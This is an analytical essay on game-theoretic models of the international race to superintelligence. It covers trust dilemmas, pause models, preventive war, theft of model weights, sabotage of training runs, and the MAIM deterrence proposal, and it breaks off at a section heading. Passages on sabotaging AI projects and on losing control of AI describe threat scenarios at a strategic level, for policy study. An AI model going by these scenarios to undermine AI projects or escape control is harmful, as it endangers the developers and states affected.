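Since February 2026, Anthropic's willingness to pause has depended on how far ahead it is. A developer might also want to know whether its rivals would pause. In some contests the answer makes no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but in others each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

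*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that well-informed states would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, so each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. People who favour racing often assume instead that it is always the best choice. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by someone who teaches philosophy, quotes Aschenbrenner as saying of an international safety treaty, "This seems fanciful to me."

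### Two kinds of race

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the *prisoner's dilemma* in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both are worse off than if they had kept silent.

The LessWrong post applies this to building nuclear weapons. Suppose building them costs a country 1, and a country with a monopoly can take 2 from its rival. If both build, each spends 1 and can take nothing. The table shows the payoff to the country choosing the row.

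| | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −2 |
| Build | 1 | −1 |

Building is better in both columns, so both countries build and get −1, though both would get 0 if neither built. Trust doesn't help, because a country certain that the other would refrain would still build.

In a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, racing is the better choice only if the other side races. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma because racing would be so dangerous even for the winner. Even if the winner avoided war and kept control of its system, the few people in charge of that system could use it to take over their own country.

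The payoffs printed in the paper don't fit this description. They give 2 to a state that holds back while the other races, and 0 to the state that races. With those numbers, holding back is best whatever the other does, and nobody needs any trust. But the text says that a state should race if the other does, so the two numbers appear to have been swapped. This is the corrected table:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
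|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A state gets a payoff of 10 from holding back and 2 from racing if the other state holds back, but 0 from holding back and 1 from racing if the other races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and both states prefer mutual restraint.

### How much trust is enough?

A state can rarely be certain what its rival will do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing if 10*p* is at least 1 + *p*, or if *p* is at least 1/9. With these payoffs, holding back can be the better choice even for a state that thinks its rival will probably race.

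Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution readers to consider only the order of the numbers in their payoff tables. The order is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, but not to work out how much trust a state needs before it will hold back. The answer of 1/9 depends on numbers that Katzke and Futerman chose as an illustration.

The minimum *p* depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is *T* instead of 2, the state needs a *p* of at least 1/(11 − *T*).

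| Payoff for racing alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | No amount is enough |

Above 10, racing alone is better than mutual restraint, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

Hope of a singleton can cause this change. A government that expects a race to end in an uncontrollable machine or a war might value racing alone at 2. If its leaders become convinced that their superintelligence would obey them and permanently secure their country's position, they might value it at 12, even though the technology is the same. Someone who wants a singleton to end competition also has less reason to value mutual restraint, because it leaves the competitors in place. If they value mutual restraint at 6, racing alone need only be worth slightly more than that to create a prisoner's dilemma.

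The trust that states need depends on more than the gap in payoff between mutual restraint and a mutual race. *The Manhattan Trap* says that states need less trust when this gap is wider, and infers that inspections could be far from perfect. But the gap is 9 in every row of the table, while the trust needed varies from 11 per cent to more than any inspector could provide. A state has little reason to trust a rival that would do almost as well by racing alone as by holding back, even if a mutual race would be disastrous.

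One of the paper's examples requires much more trust than its table does. In it, the United States is about to develop a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it waits, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead. It considers that outcome just as bad, because China would either lose control too or gain a decisive military advantage. So the United States races, despite a 10 per cent risk to human survival and an 80 per cent chance that China would not build one.

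In this example the United States would wait only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would hold back. It needs that much trust because it is close to winning. By racing now it can avoid being left behind, at a risk of only 10 per cent. Two states that are years from success might need much less trust to hold back, which is a reason to seek an agreement early.

### What a bigger prize does

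RAND has returned to the prisoner's dilemma to study AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

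A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this value is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, which the report calls a coordination game.

In the model, a country that holds back always gives up the gain from accelerating, but it avoids the loss *c* only if its rival holds back too. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the country trusts its rival to do the same with a probability of at least the gain divided by *c*.

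Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that is slower than its rival has a 25 per cent chance of winning. The gain from accelerating is 2. If the added danger amounts to a loss of 4, each country needs to be 50 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If being first becomes worth 26, the gain rises to 6, which exceeds the loss, and both countries accelerate however much they trust each other.

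The same rule fits Tan's bleak conclusion about a state that is certain its rival will go ahead, since a country with no trust will not hold back, however large the cost. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues, unlike him, model the choice before a race begins. He also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of ending civilisation, will not slow the race. In the RAND model, a warning shot that raised both countries' estimate of *c* from 4 to 8 would lower the trust they need from 50 to 25 per cent, but it would not restrain countries with no trust at all.

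*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares the value of winning with the harm of a catastrophe, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the contest becomes a trust dilemma once the risk of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. The threshold is 1 per cent if the catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50 per cent if the two are equal.

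These figures don't depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back doesn't have to worry about losing. But the worse losing would be, the more trust the state needs. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and the risk is 20 per cent. If losing safely is worth −1, the post's payoffs imply that a state should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure its rival will too. If losing safely is as bad as the catastrophe, the state has to be at least 80 per cent sure.

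When people come to expect a singleton, the hope of winning can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and the fear of losing can make a trust dilemma much harder to solve. The hope is the bigger obstacle, because better assurances could in principle overcome the fear.

A large prize can make companies race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, this happens once the market exceeds a critical size.

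### Four possible worlds

In the pause-or-race model that Roussel and colleagues developed, the outcome depends on four quantities:

- **The capability gap:** how far the leader is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage:** this runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control:** how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A cost of 5 means that the catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
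- **Uncertainty:** how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its system is completely safe.

These assumptions lead to four possible worlds. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Trust", both prefer to pause, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The table uses the paper's formulas to show when each world arises in a winner-take-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale).

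| World | Cost of losing control if the states are level | Cost if the leader is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

When the states are level, a lot depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, they could end up either pausing or racing. With a lead of 0.2, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races, once a catastrophe is more than 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard then has no need to fear that the leader will race, but it may still race if it is tempted to overtake, and reassurance would not remove that temptation.

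The hope of a more valuable prize makes racing more likely in this model too, because the harm of a catastrophe is measured relative to the value of winning. Suppose two evenly matched states think a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good. They will both pause, even without trust. If they decide a win is worth four times as much as they had thought, the same catastrophe is only 2.5 times as bad as a win is good, and they will pause only if they trust each other. If they decide a win is worth ten times as much, the catastrophe is only as bad as a win is good, and they race.

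In this model, a pause only delays superintelligence. After both states pause, one of them still wins, and the other gets nothing because the contest is winner-take-all. The model therefore shows when states would delay superintelligence to make it safe, but not whether they would give it up. The RAND model is similar, since someone always develops AGI even if neither country accelerates. In *The Manhattan Trap* and the LessWrong post, by contrast, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence.

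An agreement not to build superintelligence could be more stable than an agreement to build it carefully. Building carefully only slows the contest, so a state that dreads losing may still race to improve its chances, even when it fully trusts its rival to hold back. If both states agree not to build it at all, the contest ends, and a state that trusts its rival no longer has to fear losing.

The 15 per cent figure is also open to question. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, but the figure in the model should measure the extra danger that comes from racing, and pausing is treated as removing all danger. The figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. At 15 per cent, if the states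 are level, mutual restraint is possible only when the cost of losing control is above 1.6. At 5 per cent, that threshold rises to 2.9.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The formulas follow from the paper's payoffs, so any bias would be in the assumptions.

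Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium appears limited now, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence comes from 2023, including Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to develop the tools for a slowdown. These statements show growing concern among people who build AI, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do.

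### When the contest lasts for years

In most of these models each side chooses once, but real developers can change course and respond to each other. Cooperation is often easier in a repeated game, because a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a shared risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

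The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At risks in between, both racing and restraint are stable, much as in a trust dilemma. Under restraint, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may move some distance beyond what is safe and then wait. The firms in this model don't care about anyone else's losses, so restraint can arise from self-interest alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that existential risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation between the United States and China.

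A bid for a singleton is harder to restrain in this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither firm can ever put the other out of the contest, so each can always respond to the other. But a firm that could gain a decisive lead by cheating would not have to fear its rival's response. Restraint is also harder to sustain when the firms' new capabilities stay hidden for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

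Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated version of the game, in which AGI may arrive in any round and ends the game when it does. Until then, the countries earn money from ordinary progress in AI. If careful development is more profitable in the meantime, they may cooperate even if the prize would otherwise tempt them to race. This works best while AGI still seems far away. Suppose the temptation to accelerate exceeds the added danger by 4.5. If there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, careful development has to earn an extra 0.5 a round to keep a country from accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn an extra 4.5 a round.

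Companies and states may also accelerate if doing so earns more money straight away, even when the danger outweighs the value of being first. This is particularly likely if they think AGI is many years off.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, is more optimistic. He sets three conditions for lasting cooperation: developers must gain enough from sharing their knowledge, inspections must be affordable, and the punishment for cheating must be credible. In his model, an audit catches a cheating developer 80 per cent of the time.

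Young only sketches a proof, and the sketch has serious gaps. It relies on a theorem about players who can observe each other perfectly, but his audits miss a fifth of the cheating they look for. His formula also counts the penalty as a gain for the cheat instead of a loss, so a harsher penalty makes cooperation harder. A corrected version might still support his conclusion, but it would have to allow for a cheat that wins before anyone can punish it.

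The model used as a theoretical benchmark in *Humans Are More Diverse* suggests that players may hold back only when the risk of an accident is very high. Players in the model compete with different strategies, and the more successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk of an accident is 10 per cent, the most common strategy is to take the unsafe option every time. At 60 per cent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the other player. At 90 per cent, it is to start safe and then copy. However, an accident in this game harms only the winner.

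### Whose payoffs?

*The Manhattan Trap* treats each state as a single rational agent that cares most about its survival, but a state's leaders may have other priorities. Citizens might value a race that their country wins at 2, because they fear war and a machine nobody can control. A president who expects to rule the world afterwards might value it at 12. The citizens would then be in a trust dilemma with the other country's citizens, and their president would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues mention a milder version of this problem, in which a party trying to win the next election acts against the country's long-term interests.

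A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live almost for ever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replies that most government officials don't take this into account, but that the heads of AI companies may well do so.

Leaders may also underrate the danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that AI developers tend to overlook danger because they believe what lets them see themselves as good. It also cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union both risked nuclear war to gain a strategic advantage. The crisis is good evidence that leaders will take such risks, but both governments backed down once the danger was plain. Leaders in a race to superintelligence might not get a chance to back down.

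Some leaders acknowledge the danger. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If they also think a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

One optimistic government may be enough to start a race. Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20. By the post's formula, the optimistic government will race whatever its rival does. If the cautious government realises this, it will race too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, and list this as a limitation of their model.

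Even in a trust dilemma, promises can't assure each state that the other will hold back. In the corrected table, a state that races gets 2 if the other holds back and 1 if the other also races, so a state that secretly plans to race has good reason to promise restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* considers binding commitments that would change the payoffs, but concludes that no realistic commitment could do so when a state's survival is at stake. It relies mainly on verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing but doesn't change the payoffs.

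The paper also suggests that states could largely trust each other without inspections if each knew the other was rational. But a rational state will race if it prefers winning alone to mutual restraint, so each side would also have to know what the other wants. A government that publicly seeks a singleton gives its rival a strong reason to think it would race whatever anyone else did. Even a rival that would hold back if it saw an 11 per cent chance of restraint from the other side might then judge the chance to be lower than that.

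## How might rivals respond to a bid for dominance?

A government that learns of another country's bid for a singleton could race harder, steal the technology, sabotage the project or go to war. International relations scholars worked out why states do such things long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. A country that builds tanks because it fears invasion gives its neighbour reason to fear invasion too. The neighbour builds tanks of its own, and both countries end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted to attack.

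Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when states can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Building a fortress alarms the neighbours less than building tanks, because a fortress can't be used to invade them.

A bid for a singleton gives rivals two reasons to fear it. A decisive strategic advantage by definition lets attack beat defence, and rivals cannot tell from abroad whether a lead is meant to protect a democracy or to rule the world.

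Scholars disagree about whether outsiders could tell a bid from ordinary AI development. *The Manhattan Trap* says that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military AI is hard to distinguish, because AI's military and civilian uses are closely entangled and often work identically. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A bid would be easy to recognise if it were run from a single giant compound in a desert, but not if it were run by a company that trains chatbots and automated AI researchers in the same buildings. A nervous rival might treat such a company's ordinary progress as part of a bid.

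### Why a weaker state might strike first

War is expensive, so two governments that can foresee its likely result should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers was the *commitment problem*. A state that is growing stronger can promise to respect today's settlement, but it will have little reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore launch a *preventive attack* before the growing state becomes too powerful.

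Suppose two equally strong states share something worth 10 a year for the next ten years. Either could start a war now, with an even chance of winning and keeping everything, but the war would leave each of them 20 worse off. Fighting is worth 30 to each state (half of 100, minus 20), while an equal split is worth 50, so they keep the peace.

Now suppose that one state will complete a superintelligence in a year and could then take everything. Even if it gives its rival all of the first year's 10, the rival can expect nothing afterwards, so the rival does better by fighting for 30 than by waiting for 10. Both states would prefer an equal split that lasted, but they have no way to make it last.

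In this example the rival would wait if the damage to it from a war exceeded 40. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which is why nuclear powers rarely consider attacking each other to stop a shift in power. A bid for a singleton could weaken this restraint by making the alternative to war look almost as bad.

### A project that could cancel a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons protect a weaker state only if enough of them would survive an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that removing the incentive for a first strike meant favouring weapons that could survive one. Chinese strategists also emphasise that each side should remain vulnerable to the other. If one side had a superintelligence that could find and destroy the other's missiles, only the other side would remain vulnerable.

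*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage, subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its enemies with new drones or cyberweapons but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly would not have to fear even those. A state watching a rival's project from outside may not know which of the two it is about to face.

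Fearon doubts that a monopoly is possible. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a well-prepared nuclear power could deploy decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with enormous economic and conventional military superiority couldn't safely invade it. If he is right, the weaker state in the example would keep some bargaining power after its rival finished the superintelligence, and so would have much less of the motive for war that Fearon identified in his earlier argument.

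But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if the strike is technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears might make states quicker to shoot in a crisis. Convincing a government that its missiles are safe would be hard if its rival was publicly promising lasting military supremacy.

### Speeding up

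Rivals' mildest response is to speed up their own AI development. This response most directly supports the objection that a bid for dominance worsens the competition it is meant to end. Rendall and colleagues share Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that talk of a race could push China into one, but they note that AI competition does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

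Acceleration only makes sense for a country that has some hope of catching up. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. A bid for dominance might therefore produce a faster race with the nearest rival and attacks from those further behind.

Sarah Kreps argues that acceleration could make the world safer. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states must guess each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument offers little support for a bid, because it depends on transparency as well as speed, and a state that wants to dominate its rivals has good reasons to hide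 its progress.

### Stealing the technology

A rival that can't keep up might copy the leader's work. The most valuable target is a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone who steals them has a copy of the model without paying to develop it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. They also point out that an American project would need many Chinese nationals among its top researchers.

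Tighter security has drawbacks. *The Manhattan Trap* mentions disconnecting computers from outside networks and keeping researchers under intense surveillance. These measures would be expensive and might drive away talented people. Concentrating the work in one secure place would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack, and spies could still bribe, blackmail or persuade an insider.

Stealing the leader's model doesn't guarantee parity, however. The thief needs enough chips to run it, and the leader keeps improving its own. If the leader's capability doubles every month, three-month-old weights are an eighth as capable as its current system. Theft would therefore close the gap most when progress is slow, but arguments for a decisive advantage assume that progress is fast.

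A frightened rival might still prefer theft to violence. A government that expects to steal a copy of the leader's system within weeks has less reason to bomb the data centre that produced it.

### Sabotaging the project

A saboteur could recruit an insider to alter the training data, or break in and make the chips fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. The project's engineers might spend weeks looking for an ordinary bug instead.

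*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states will use sabotage against a weapon they fear, but Iran continued to enrich uranium after the attacks, and North Korea built the bomb. Sabotage can delay a project, which may be enough for a rival only a few months behind, but it would probably have to be repeated.

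Sabotage is tempting because a state loses far less by attempting it than by going to war. In the earlier example, suppose that the weaker state loses 5 by making an attempt, and that success restores the equal split. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of success. If it could also start a war in which the weaker state would lose a further 200, an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success would be worthwhile only if the risk of starting that war was below 7.5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why small differences in how leaders judge the risk of escalation could change the decision.

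### Going to war

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state might attack a rival's data centres and chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. Knowing that both sides wanted to avoid all-out nuclear war, it might judge a limited attack less dangerous than letting the rival finish its project. Being able to attack without nuclear weapons could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to bring full retaliation.

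Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. An attack might not eliminate the programme. It is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race could also start a war indirectly by adding to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

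RAND has studied the question in more detail. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework for judging the pressure on a state to attack. In Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the key variables are:

- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well an attack would work
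- how much an attack would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway.

The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting benefit to whoever gets it first. The same beliefs make a bid for a singleton attractive. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark sees a problem for people who advise governments, because the officials who best understand how powerful AI may become could also be the most willing to use force.

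*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely. Attacks appear more likely, however, when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when others are trying to prevent one, so the leader may be more dangerous than the states behind it. In a precedent from the early 1960s, the United States, which already had a large nuclear arsenal, considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it.

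Trying to found a singleton could lead to conflict, which is a problem for people who hope that one would bring peace. A singleton has to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, so its founder must stop every other country from building a comparable system. If a rival refuses, the founder has to use force or give up the singleton.

### What happens in role-playing exercises

Nobody has seen states respond to an actual bid, so researchers have tried simulating one. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues describes *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies, and draws on 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to sustain them, and cybersecurity strongly affected who stayed ahead. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.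 Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought such states would probably feel justified in attacking if no earlier treaty protected their autonomy.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on another exercise, Two Moonshots. Participants who thought falling behind China was worse than the threat to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants' willingness to endanger stability depended on what advantage they thought the first country to reach AGI would have.

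Such games are weak evidence of how likely a war is. The designers decide how powerful AI becomes, how fast it improves and whether an attack would work, and players who came to act out a race may be reluctant to do nothing. Players also face no real losses if they misjudge. The *Intelligence Rising* paper relies on the experience of the people who ran the games, rather than on an experiment that compared different rules. The exercises are more useful for finding responses that planners might overlook. The Two Moonshots results do, however, agree with RAND's separate finding that beliefs about the prize matter a great deal.

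### Can a bid avoid provoking anyone?

*The Manhattan Trap* finds only three ways a state might pursue superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals are unaware of what superintelligence would mean, the project stays secret, or the rivals believe they have a good chance of winning the race. Katzke and Futerman don't think a state that races can safely rely on any of them.

If rivals are unaware, they aren't racing, so there is no need to beat them. This is a good reply to someone who wants to build superintelligence only because China might. It has less force against someone who wants a singleton to end competition altogether, since unaware rivals would make that easier. The bid would still have to finish before rivals became aware of it, and publicity makes this less likely. Dario Amodei has written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps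 an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* cites this as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry about their security.

A project on this scale would be hard to hide because it uses enormous amounts of electricity, buys chips in bulk and hires well-known researchers. But a state might still conceal how well its systems work. Its rivals would then know that a bid was under way without knowing how close it was to success. That uncertainty could lead them to delay an attack, or to attack long before the project was dangerous.

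Rivals who think they can win have less reason to risk war. But they will think so only if the race is close, and then the leader has no time to spare for safety. In the precipice model, a short lead leaves little room for precautions when enmity is high. A long lead would allow more precautions, but the rival would see that it was about to lose and have more reason to risk war.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the project's results, they can keep pace and the bid gains nothing, but if they can't, they may have to attack to avoid defeat. In practice, a project will probably leak some information and protect the rest. A rival might learn enough to be frightened but not enough to catch up, which would be worse for the leader than either perfect security or none. Or it might steal enough to stay only a few months behind and decide to tolerate the gap. The dilemma is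 therefore less strict than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests, but a bidder can't escape it just by improving security.

### Threatening to sabotage every bid

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes using the likelihood of sabotage to deter bids for dominance. They expect a stand-off that they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that builds a superintelligence puts every other state in danger if it loses control of the system, and has them at its mercy if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project in either case, and a government that knows this should not start one.

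Hendrycks and colleagues describe how rival states' responses could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. They estimate that building data centres underground to protect them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

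They also think a bid could do serious harm even if it failed. In one of their scenarios, an American project pulls ahead of China, survives every attempt at sabotage and stays under control, but never produces a superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China treats the attempt as a grave escalation.

If MAIM works, it would slow the race as well as prevent a singleton. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a racer tries to slow only its opponent. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A state retaliates for a nuclear strike after everyone has seen it, but it would have to sabotage a superintelligence project before the project succeeded, based on a guess about what its rival was about to build.

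The penalty is also smaller. A country that starts a nuclear war may be destroyed, but one that loses a training run can try again. Suppose a successful bid would be worth 50 times the cost of the project, and sabotage destroys only what the bidder has spent. The bid is then worth making unless sabotage is at least 98 per cent likely to succeed. Threats against other targets, at the top of the ladder, would raise the penalty but also bring the two countries closer to war.

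#### Detecting a bid

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a stable stand-off requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. Visibility may be hard to achieve because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI capability as they would count planes or missiles, and existing measurements are often unreliable. Rivals could also have little time to act. In Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, they would have only three months between the point at which the system does most of its own improvement and strong superintelligence.

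Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying is currently easy enough and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting, examining a rival's code on site and reporting only whether the facility was breaking the rules, so that no human inspector learned any secrets. They call this speculative. It would also require each side to trust an AI inspector that its rival had strong reasons to deceive.

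#### Drawing a red line

States also have to know what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. But a developer could approach this gradually. Its systems might do 30 per cent of the research one year, 60 per cent the next and 90 per cent the year after. A rival that attacks at 60 per cent may start a conflict over a project that would have failed, but if it waits for full automation, it may be too late to stop the project.

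*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that AI powers make the escalation ladder clear in advance and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from everyday services. A bidder could learn from the ladder what its rivals might do, but not how far it can go before they do it. The paper itself lists defining these thresholds among its "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution and need continual adjustment.

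#### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that deterrence risks military escalation. They worry particularly about AI projects becoming very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, because missile strikes would then be the only credible threat left and the stand-off would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard missile strikes as a last resort and think they will probably be unnecessary. They want states to prepare a wider range of cyberattacks to avoid needing missiles, and to build data centres far from cities in case missiles are used. They also hope that covert attacks will cause little diplomatic damage because they leave few traces. But deterrence works only if the bidder knows that its rivals are able and willing to act. If engineers blame a failed training run on a software bug, they will try to fix it and start again.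 If they suspect sabotage but can't tell who did it, their government may retaliate against the wrong country. Mueller likewise warns that hidden attacks weaken any deterrent based on punishment.

Some critics want to make attacks pointless rather than rely on them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development across many protected data centres, so that no single strike could stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, along with ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

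Fortifying data centres conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on their remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Once finished, a well-protected data centre gives a rival less reason to attack. But a rival that sees one under construction may think a bid for dominance is being prepared, and strike before the protection is complete. Governments that prefer resilience would therefore do better to build it early, before anyone has reason to think that a bid is close to success.

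## What does the race for the atomic bomb show?

The Soviet Union had to respond when the United States built the atomic bomb, whereas no state has yet had to respond to a serious bid for superintelligence. The Americans had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) treats this history as a warning. The bomb gave the United States unequalled influence, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy estimated the odds of the Cuban Missile Crisis escalating to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

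The comparison with the atomic bomb is loose. The Americans began the project because they thought they might be losing a race, not because they wanted to dominate the world.

### The race with Germany

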